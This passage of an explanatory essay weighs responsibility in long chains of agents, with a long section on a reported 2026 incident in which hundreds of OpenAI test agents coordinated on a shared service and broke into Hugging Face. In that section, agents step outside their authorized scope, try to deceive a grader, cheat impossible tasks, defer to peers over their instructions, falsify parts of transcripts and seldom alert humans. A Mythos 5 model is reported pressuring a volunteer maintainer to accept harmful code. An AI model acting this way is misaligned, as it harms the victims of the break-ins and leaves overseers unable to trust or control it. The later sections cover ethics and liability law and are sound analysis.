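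Single agents running on Meta's Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". Flint and colleagues point out that these biases are not the same as misalignment with human values, and choosing between two words is very different from making a loan proposal. Still, their experiment shows that a group can depart from its members' preferences even when no agent has a narrow job or has dropped a limit.

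Interaction can also improve what agents do. Flint and colleagues cite earlier research in which pairs of models gave more accurate and truthful answers after a debate. *CuriousTogether* (2026) compared single agents with groups on difficult questions of moral judgement. Groups did better overall and tended to call conduct unacceptable, while single agents tended to call it acceptable. After discussion, groups were more likely to notice that an excuse did not justify the conduct.

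These groups judged short questions and did not have to act for a client who wanted a particular answer. They were also organized differently from Shen's teams. The agents discussed the same question and decided by vote, so an objection counted even if the others disagreed. In the consultancy, an objector had no vote and could lose its place in the conversation.

Discussion still had weaknesses. The agents disagreed very little by the end, which *CuriousTogether* interprets as a sign that they were too ready to agree. A group whose members mostly began with the wrong answer might therefore have had trouble correcting it. Groups also rejected some reasonable excuses that single agents accepted. A consultancy that voted this way might well have turned the bank down, but would probably have turned away some honest clients too.

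## AI agents that entered real systems in 2026: who answered for it

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, far more than in any of these experimental teams, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had asked them to attack the company. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

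### What the agents were told

Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can break into a program through one particular flaw. Under the instructions, the agent could use only that flaw and would fail if it used any other route. OpenAI relied on the sandbox, the closed environment where the agents worked, to keep them off the internet and away from one another. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. METR's summary of the instructions mentions no separate rule about other companies' systems.

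Agents often worked out that limit for themselves. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". In the transcripts METR checked for this, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. These agents crossed a limit they had recognized, unlike agents that had lost one in a brief or a summary.

Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among these 198. An agent with an impossible task could reach its target only by cheating, like a Wells Fargo banker whose customers wanted no more products.

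The agents soon found a way to work out the answers, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for using a forbidden route. They spent days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI had not set up any such check and they could have passed by submitting the answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. The two accounts may differ mostly in emphasis, since METR found that 97 of 100 agents were interested in the grader and 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' work.

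Clearer written limits might have helped. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tested the models with the software and standing instructions of its commercial coding product, which encourage an agent to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed. The company also has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than its experiments.

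### How the agents cited one another

The agents found they could leave messages in a shared internal service meant for downloading software, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. The agent that started the main message board was stuck on an impossible task and asked for help. It later passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted these often passed parts of them on, forming a chain of delegation with no human at its head. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

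On 11 July hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some agents, including one that wrote, "We should obey collective," gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt.

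OpenAI trains its models to divide work among sub-agents through an official tool. In its report, OpenAI suggests that the unauthorized collaboration arose from this training, and according to Anderson, the company believes the training played an important role in making agents defer to one another. This is plausible because a sub-agent is supposed to accept work from an orchestrator, and an assignment on the board looked much the same. But OpenAI inferred the connection from past training records and did not report a comparison with a model trained without the tool. METR did not investigate the question.

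Other evidence suggests that deference was only part of the cause. Of the 100 agents METR examined from the hour when joining peaked, 25 appeared to be following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 appeared to be trying to help their peers. An AI system produced these counts, and METR had no time to check them carefully. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so its peers may have given it an excuse to cheat more than a motive. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

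At least one agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it complied. As in the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, one agent's refusal did not stop the other agents. No agent tried to alert a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed passwords.

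### The people who could have stopped it

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | A team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared software service | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
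| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, revoked access and started a clean copy |
| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see how significant the communication was. Responders had identified a message board on 27 June. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy may explain why the leaders did not know, but it does not explain the advice to let the test continue. If a court applied the "should have known" standard from the law of command responsibility, the June alert would be important evidence.

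Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's report as an account of warning signs the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It has promised to centralize incident handling and monitor the agents' reasoning more closely. So OpenAI accepts that its models carried out the attack and that its controls were inadequate, but not that it broke the law.

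The independent investigation did not examine these human decisions. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and the test, and left out OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, though METR says this did not affect anything important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

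METR's researchers also had to delegate. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so they used AI agents as analysts, which often delegated to sub-agents of their own. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One analyst failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's files. A second suggested that the behaviour was less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it. Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility. METR noticed it, but expects that it missed other errors.

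### Suppliers and the victim

The agents launched much of the attack from a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. In a statement to Reuters, reproduced by Willison, Modal's technology chief said that the customer had left the environment open to anyone on the internet and that nobody had compromised Modal's platform. METR's account matches this. The agents also exploited flaws in another supplier's software and in Hugging Face's systems, and used passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had exposed online.

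The attack depended on all these weaknesses, but nothing suggests that the suppliers or Hugging Face knew about the test. OpenAI had trained the models, removed the filters, run the test and managed the network, so its suppliers have a stronger case for blaming OpenAI than it has for blaming them.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent matters most in a criminal case, because US federal law on computer intrusion generally requires intentional or knowing access. A civil court could still find OpenAI negligent.

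### Other companies' explanations

Anthropic attributed intrusions by its models to evaluations with misconfigured test environments. Meta cited a misconfiguration by its partner Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. Both explanations identify a human mistake, which is more useful than blaming a rogue machine. But a misconfiguration explains only how an agent could reach a real system, not why it attacked what it found there. Meta's explanation also places the mistake with a contractor, although a developer that has a partner test its model still has to decide what safeguards to require.

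The developer and the tester were also separate in a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed on 4 August. During the institute's cybersecurity testing, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pressured the volunteer maintainer of a piece of public software to accept harmful code. Anderson reports that copies of the model also coordinated across tests through public websites. Anthropic had trained the model and the institute was running the test, so both had some control over what happened, but the volunteer had none.

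Developers also have to tell the people affected. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about an incident involving a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and acknowledged it only later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Victims who don't know who entered their systems can't hold anyone responsible, and Hugging Face was in that position for several days in July.

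### The lawsuits

The Iowa Attorney General, one of a coalition of state officials who demanded answers from OpenAI in August, blamed the company for managing a security test badly. On 29 September the nonprofit law group LASST sued OpenAI in a California court. The suit's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It wants the court to prevent further hacking, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

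LASST could have relied on the rule from the Hilton case if the 700 agents had been employees, but it is unclear whether courts will extend that rule to AI systems. Plaintiffs have a safer argument if they focus on what the company's own staff did or failed to do.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and allows for up to 100 defendants to be identified later.

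California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. It is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure refers to losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public.

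The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on how the company discovered the attack. The complaint says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's report says the company detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but if every laboratory knew of the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

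### What the law does with the claim that the AI acted alone

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that others were at fault. Because the law refers to harm to the plaintiff, a court may have to decide whether it covers suits by a state or an advocacy group that the agents did not attack.

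The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

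The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face, even if the attack had happened in Europe a year later. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. OpenAI also never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, which was an internal research prototype. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped businesses more, because it would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A European company in Hugging Face's position would depend mainly on national negligence rules.

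The law is least settled when the developer, the tester and the host are different companies. Suppose a contractor misconfigures a test and the developer's model breaks into a hospital's network. Both companies appear to fall under Assembly Bill 316, the developer for developing the model and the contractor for using it. Neither could then argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously, but each could still argue that the other was at fault. In American law, someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, with exceptions for especially dangerous work. A court would have to decide whether testing an AI system's hacking skills with its safeguards off is dangerous enough to qualify. Ordinary negligence rules would apply to a cloud host that neither developed, modified nor used the model.

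The companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract, but that contract would not bind the hospital, which would need evidence of who had done what. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held the transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, apparently as tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see.

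## Whether responsibility is divided along a chain or only harder to find

The contractor, the developer and the cloud host in the hospital example could each say that it contributed only a little to the break-in. That excuse assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so each party's share shrinks as more parties take part. Whether the excuse is sound determines whether a long chain leaves each person in it less responsible or only makes the responsible people harder to find.

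Suppose an inspector has banned a ferry from sailing because its bow door is cracked. The owner tells her manager to run the morning service anyway, the manager tells the dispatcher, the dispatcher clears the ferry, and the captain sails it. All four know about the crack. The door gives way and 40 passengers drown. The argument for division would run as follows:

1. Each of the four made only a small contribution to the deaths.
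2. A person's responsibility for a harm is proportional to his contribution to it.
3. Therefore each of the four bears only a small part of the responsibility.

On an equal split, each would answer for ten deaths.

### Counting contributions

If every link was necessary, the first premise looks false. If the dispatcher had refused, nobody else could have cleared the ferry, and all 40 passengers would have lived. The same is true of the other three links. Measured this way, the four contributions add up to 160 deaths, so they cannot be shares of a total of 40.

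Now suppose that a willing substitute was available for each of them. No single refusal would have saved anyone, so by the same measure each contribution was zero. The second premise then implies that nobody is responsible, although four people knowingly sent out a dangerous ferry. The political theorist Dennis Thompson discusses this excuse ("If I hadn't done it, someone else would have") in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). The excuse clears one person by pointing to another who would have been responsible instead, but that person could also point to someone else. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. By that test the captain helped cause the deaths, even though a substitute would have taken his place.

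The excuse is better when the substitute would have done something worse. Thompson discusses a Nazi officer who stayed in his post for that reason, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on one of his earlier articles. But the ferry's captain could not use this defence, because his substitute would only have sailed the same ferry.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) proposed measuring a person's degree of causal responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other people's acts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan build on this approach in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* to study how people judge members of a group. The table applies the formula to the dispatcher.

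| Situation | Her equal share of the deaths | Deaths her refusal alone would have prevented | Her degree of causal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every link is necessary | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| A substitute is waiting for each person | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A second dispatcher also clears the ferry, and one clearance is enough | 8 | 0 | 1/2 |

A waiting substitute does not lower the first dispatcher's score, because he never acted, but a second dispatcher who did act halves it. That may be reasonable for causation, but it would be a strange way to measure blame, since she did the same thing with the same knowledge in both cases.

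### Parfit and Kutz

Derek Parfit attacked the idea of a fixed total in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called his target the share-of-the-total view, on which someone who acts with others produces only his share of the result. In one of his examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a hundred trapped miners to safety. A rescuer can be one of the four, or he can go elsewhere and save ten other people by himself, in which case a fifth person will take his place on the platform. On the share-of-the-total view he should join the four, because his share of that rescue would be 25 lives. But if he goes elsewhere, 110 people will live instead of 100.

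The view can also go wrong in the other direction. If nobody can replace the rescuer and he could save 50 people elsewhere, the view implies that he should go, because 50 is more than his share of 25. The hundred miners would then die. In both cases Parfit ignores shares and compares what happens if the rescuer joins with what happens if he does not.

By that comparison, all four people on the ferry act wrongly when every link is necessary. Parfit added that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases every victim's pain too slightly for anyone to notice. Together they cause agony, and Parfit thought each of them acts wrongly.

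This principle gives an awkward result when a substitute is waiting. Parfit identified the group that does the harm as the smallest group that would have prevented it if all its members had acted differently. To keep the ferry in port, the captain and his substitute would both have had to refuse, so the group seems to include the substitute, even though he spent the morning at home.

Christopher Kutz avoids this difficulty by basing responsibility on participation. In his dissertation, *Complicity* (1996), he observed that serious collective harms usually involve people whose own contributions are distant or marginal, and that individualist ideas of responsibility largely overlook such harms. In a book of the same name (2000), he argued that a person who intentionally takes part in others' wrongdoing is accountable for what they do, regardless of how much difference he makes. One of his examples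 is the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that hardly any crew member could have changed the outcome. This principle makes the captain accountable for the drownings, but not the substitute who stayed at home.

Kutz's principle may hold too many people accountable. A ticket seller who knew about the ban also took part in running the ferry. Kutz can reply that accountability allows for different responses, so the victims' families may demand far more from the owner than from the ticket seller. The principle also leaves some people out, because it applies only to those who know roughly what they are taking part in. The worker who cut down the pear tree did not intentionally join in breaking a promise to a tenant, and many people in a large organization are in his position. *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations* (Skerker,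 2013) applies work by Kutz and others to people who are considering joining such an organization, when they can still ask what it does.

Compensation can be divided because the families' losses come to a fixed sum, so if the owner pays more of it, the captain can pay less. But the owner is no less guilty if the captain turns out to be guilty too. Thompson makes a related point in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004): one official can be more responsible than another without their degrees of fault matching shares of compensation.

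### Finding individuals in an organization

Even if responsibility is not divided, someone still has to identify the people who bear it. Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that the two usual answers to the problem of many hands distort responsibility.

The hierarchical answer places responsibility on whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. But superiors cannot fully control their subordinates, and some subordinates deceive them. The answer can also suit leaders. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, notes that a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the search for others who are responsible often stops at that point.

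The collective answer places responsibility on the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains that such responsibility does not attach to particular individuals. Thompson does not object to fining a company or condemning a government department, but he objects to holding only the organization responsible. Its members would then all be equally guilty or all equally excused, including anyone who protested.

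Thompson's example is the 9/11 Commission, which deliberately blamed no individual. One of its chairs later said that if the report had criticized Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, the *New York Times* would have written about nothing else. Thompson understands the choice but thinks it made the report less useful. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so a reformer could not tell which jobs to redesign.

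Thompson's answer is to ask whether each person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's later book, Dobel (1988) points out that the causal test is deliberately weak and that many people therefore meet it. Among them, those with more power or knowledge are more responsible, and those who fought a policy are less responsible than those who pushed it.

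Thompson also holds people responsible for what they did in earlier jobs. He did not blame Abraham Beame for what Beame had to do as mayor of New York to control a fiscal crisis. But Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, and Thompson gave him much of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis. By these standards the ferry's owner is probably the most responsible of the four, because she had the most power to keep it in port. How much blame the captain deserves depends partly on what he would have lost by refusing.

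Thompson concedes that after investigators have blamed everyone they fairly can, the harm in the worst disasters still exceeds the sum of what those individuals did. He may be conceding too much, because a small mistake can cause an enormous disaster through bad luck, and there is no reason the blame should add up to the harm. Anyone who expects it to is assuming the fixed total of responsibility that Parfit rejected.

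His practical remedy does not depend on this point. He would appoint particular people to look for defects in an organization's structure and have them corrected, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the defects remain. He admits that this adds more hands. The overseers would have to be independent but would also need inside knowledge, which often comes from friends among the colleagues they oversee.

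### When no one knew enough

All four people on the ferry knew about the crack, but it is harder to find anyone at fault if the knowledge was scattered. Suppose the repair yard knows that the door will fail in heavy seas, but believes the ferry never leaves the harbour. The dispatcher knows that the ferry has moved to an open-sea route, but not that the door is weak. The captain knows that a storm is coming, but thinks the door is sound. Each of them acts sensibly on what they know, and the passengers still drown. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy describes how an organization gets into this position, but not whether anyone is to blame.

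David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argue in *Moral Responsibility in the Age of Bureaucracy* (Michigan Law Review, 1992) that people in a large organization have a duty to try to find out what is going on and to report possible problems to their superiors. On the morning of the storm nobody may have done anything wrong, but the yard could have asked about the route months before. Because people in organizations know that they see only part of the work, they have a reason to ask questions, and "I didn't know" is a weaker excuse.

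The proposal has drawbacks. Division of labour saves effort because people do not have to check everything, and a junior clerk who investigated every department would get no work done and probably not be given the answers. If everyone has a duty to ask, each person may also assume that someone else has asked, as Darley and Latané's students may have assumed that someone else was helping. It is therefore more reasonable to say the duty grows with the possible harm, the person's access to information and any warning he has had. The repair yard knew it was working on a door that could cause people to drown, so one question about the route was a small thing to expect of it.

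A person who neglects this duty may not be responsible for all the harm that follows. If the yard would have received a wrong answer had it asked, its failure to ask made no difference, and it seems fairer to blame it for negligence than for the deaths. Some harms are nobody's fault, and in those cases there is no responsibility for the chain to divide or hide.

Ignorance that someone has arranged is different from ignorance that arises because knowledge is scattered. *You Oughta Know* gives two motives for avoiding knowledge about one's own conduct, to keep plausible deniability and to go on thinking of oneself as a good person. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) note in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* that it is disputed whether to treat such ignorance like the ordinary kind. Thompson excuses ignorance only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

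Yet some people avoid knowledge as part of an accepted role. Luban (1999) describes how criminal defence lawyers rarely ask clients whether they did it, and cut off those who seem eager to confess. One can justify this by arguing that everyone accused of a crime needs a lawyer, and that establishing guilt is the job of others in the courtroom. An executive who does not want to hear how his managers meet their targets has no such justification, because finding out is part of his job.

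### What someone who gives a vague instruction is responsible for

Suppose the ferry's owner does not mention the ban. She tells her manager that she wants the ferry on the eight o'clock run, "whatever it takes". He forges an inspection certificate and the ferry sails.

One could hold the owner responsible only for what she meant. This fits the ordinary idea that people answer for what they choose, and it protects a speaker whose listener hears an order she did not give, as may have happened to Eisenhower. But it rewards people who avoid deciding what they mean. If the owner wanted the ferry to sail and avoided thinking about how, she did not mean for anyone to forge anything. Outsiders can also seldom prove what a speaker meant.

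Alternatively, she could be responsible for whatever was foreseeable. She could have prevented the forgery with one sentence, and she knew how much pressure she was putting on her manager. Thompson similarly holds executives responsible for a subordinate's act, even if they did not foresee that particular act, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. For example, people with strong incentives to finish a job quickly are more likely to neglect safety. But almost anything looks foreseeable after a disaster. The standard also needs a threshold, since everyone who delegates knows that something might go wrong, and the judges in the Blaškić case disagreed about where to set it.

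The strictest answer makes her responsible for every act her wording allowed. She chose the words, and nobody would have to guess what she intended or foresaw. Speakers would also have good reason to state their limits. But no instruction can list everything it forbids. Taken literally, "whatever it takes" covers murdering the inspector, and a commander who sensibly left the method open would be responsible for any atrocity he had not thought to ban. A test based on wording would also acquit some of the worst offenders. General Electric's written policy prohibited price-fixing, so by that test a superior who winked as he repeated it would have done nothing wrong.

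Foreseeability seems the best of the three standards, provided it accounts for what the speaker knew about her listener. An owner whose manager has forged papers before has more reason to be explicit than one whose manager has always been honest. The owner's intent still affects how much she is to blame, since hoping for a forgery is worse than failing to consider the possibility. None of this excuses the manager, who chose to forge the certificate.

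### Whether machines leave a gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when learning machines cause harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible. He started from the usual view that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. The machine can't be blamed either, unlike a manager who forges a certificate. Matthias thought society would have to either accept such gaps or stop using learning machines, and he considered stopping unrealistic.

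Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people sometimes lack the usual control and knowledge, but denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility. In one of her examples, a care home uses an adaptive robot to help residents stand up. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders and wrists, which nobody foresaw. Porter traces responsibility to the decision to delegate the lifting to a robot, which involved the people using it in the home and those who had designed and approved it.

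She separates whom a harm is attributable to from who is to blame for it. Tom's injury is attributable to everyone who took part in the decision. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose did not justify the risk. If none of these is true, they must still answer for Tom's injury, but nobody should blame them. A defender of Matthias could say that this is the gap he described, but it is not peculiar to machines, because the same thing happens when a patient dies after a careful surgeon has done her best.

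Others think there is a gap and that people can fill it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed that someone of sufficiently high rank could agree in advance to take responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. This would give victims somebody to hold to account. However, it could turn into the ritual that Thompson criticizes unless the person who accepts responsibility stands to lose something. It would also do little to identify designers' mistakes.

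Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the debate has conflated several problems. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision to the people it affected, no official who can explain it to the public, or nobody who recognizes a duty to prevent the harm. Separating these problems is useful because they need different remedies. A law that made the robot's manufacturer pay would compensate Tom without giving him an explanation. An engineer could explain the lawnmower's role even if nobody was to blame.

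### Laundering and crumple zones

Sometimes a person uses a machine to hide their own responsibility. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. In their first example, which involves no machine, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but fears his colleagues' anger. He leaves the decision to a committee whose members he knows agree with him. When others complain, he says the committee decided.

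Rubel and colleagues define laundering by five conditions, all of which the chair meets. He is responsible for the curriculum, and he gives someone else a causal role in it. He presents the committee as neutral, which obscures his own role, so he fails to account properly for what happened. That failure is the main wrong, because his colleagues can no longer ask him for his real reasons. He launders his agency even if the subject deserved to be dropped. A chair who expected the same result but appointed a committee because he believed in democratic decisions would not be laundering, because he would be giving his real reasons.

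Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Facebook. In 2017 reporters found that its automated system let advertisers target users in openly anti-Semitic categories and suggested other groups to enlarge the audience. The company said that it had not intended or anticipated such use. Rubel and colleagues reply that Facebook had chosen to run the system with little human oversight and avoided explaining that choice by pointing to the algorithm. This case is less clear than the chair's, because he knew what his committee would decide, while Facebook may only have been careless. They accept this but argue that the company laundered whatever responsibility it had. Readers who think that laundering requires an intention to hide something will prefer to call Facebook's conduct negligence followed by a poor explanation.

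Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. This could happen in one of Porter's examples, in which a driver is travelling in a self-driving car when a child runs into the road. The car tells her to take over but gives her too little time to do so, and it hits the child. The record would show that a human was asked to take control and failed to.

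The operator is sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the people who designed the test were also at fault, because it depended on one person staying alert for hours while the car drove itself. As with the four people on the ferry, finding one person guilty is no reason to stop looking for others who share the blame.

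### When the executor cannot be blamed

An owner who knowingly sends out a dangerous ferry is as responsible when an autopilot steers it as when a captain does. Replacing the captain with an autopilot would mean that his share of responsibility had to pass to the other three or disappear only if responsibility were a fixed total.

But the change affects the excuses she can offer. With a human captain, she might be able to say that his free choice came between her instruction and the harm. She cannot say this about an autopilot, but she may have a better claim that she could not foresee what it would do, especially if it learns during use. That claim is weak if she knew the autopilot was unpredictable when she decided to use it.

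The passengers also lose someone who was personally obliged to look after them. A captain given a vague order has a duty to ask what it means, and can be blamed if he does not. Engineers can build an autopilot that requests clarification or keeps the ferry in port, but if it does neither, only the people who built or chose it can be held responsible. Before the ferry leaves, they therefore have to settle the questions the captain would have had to ask.
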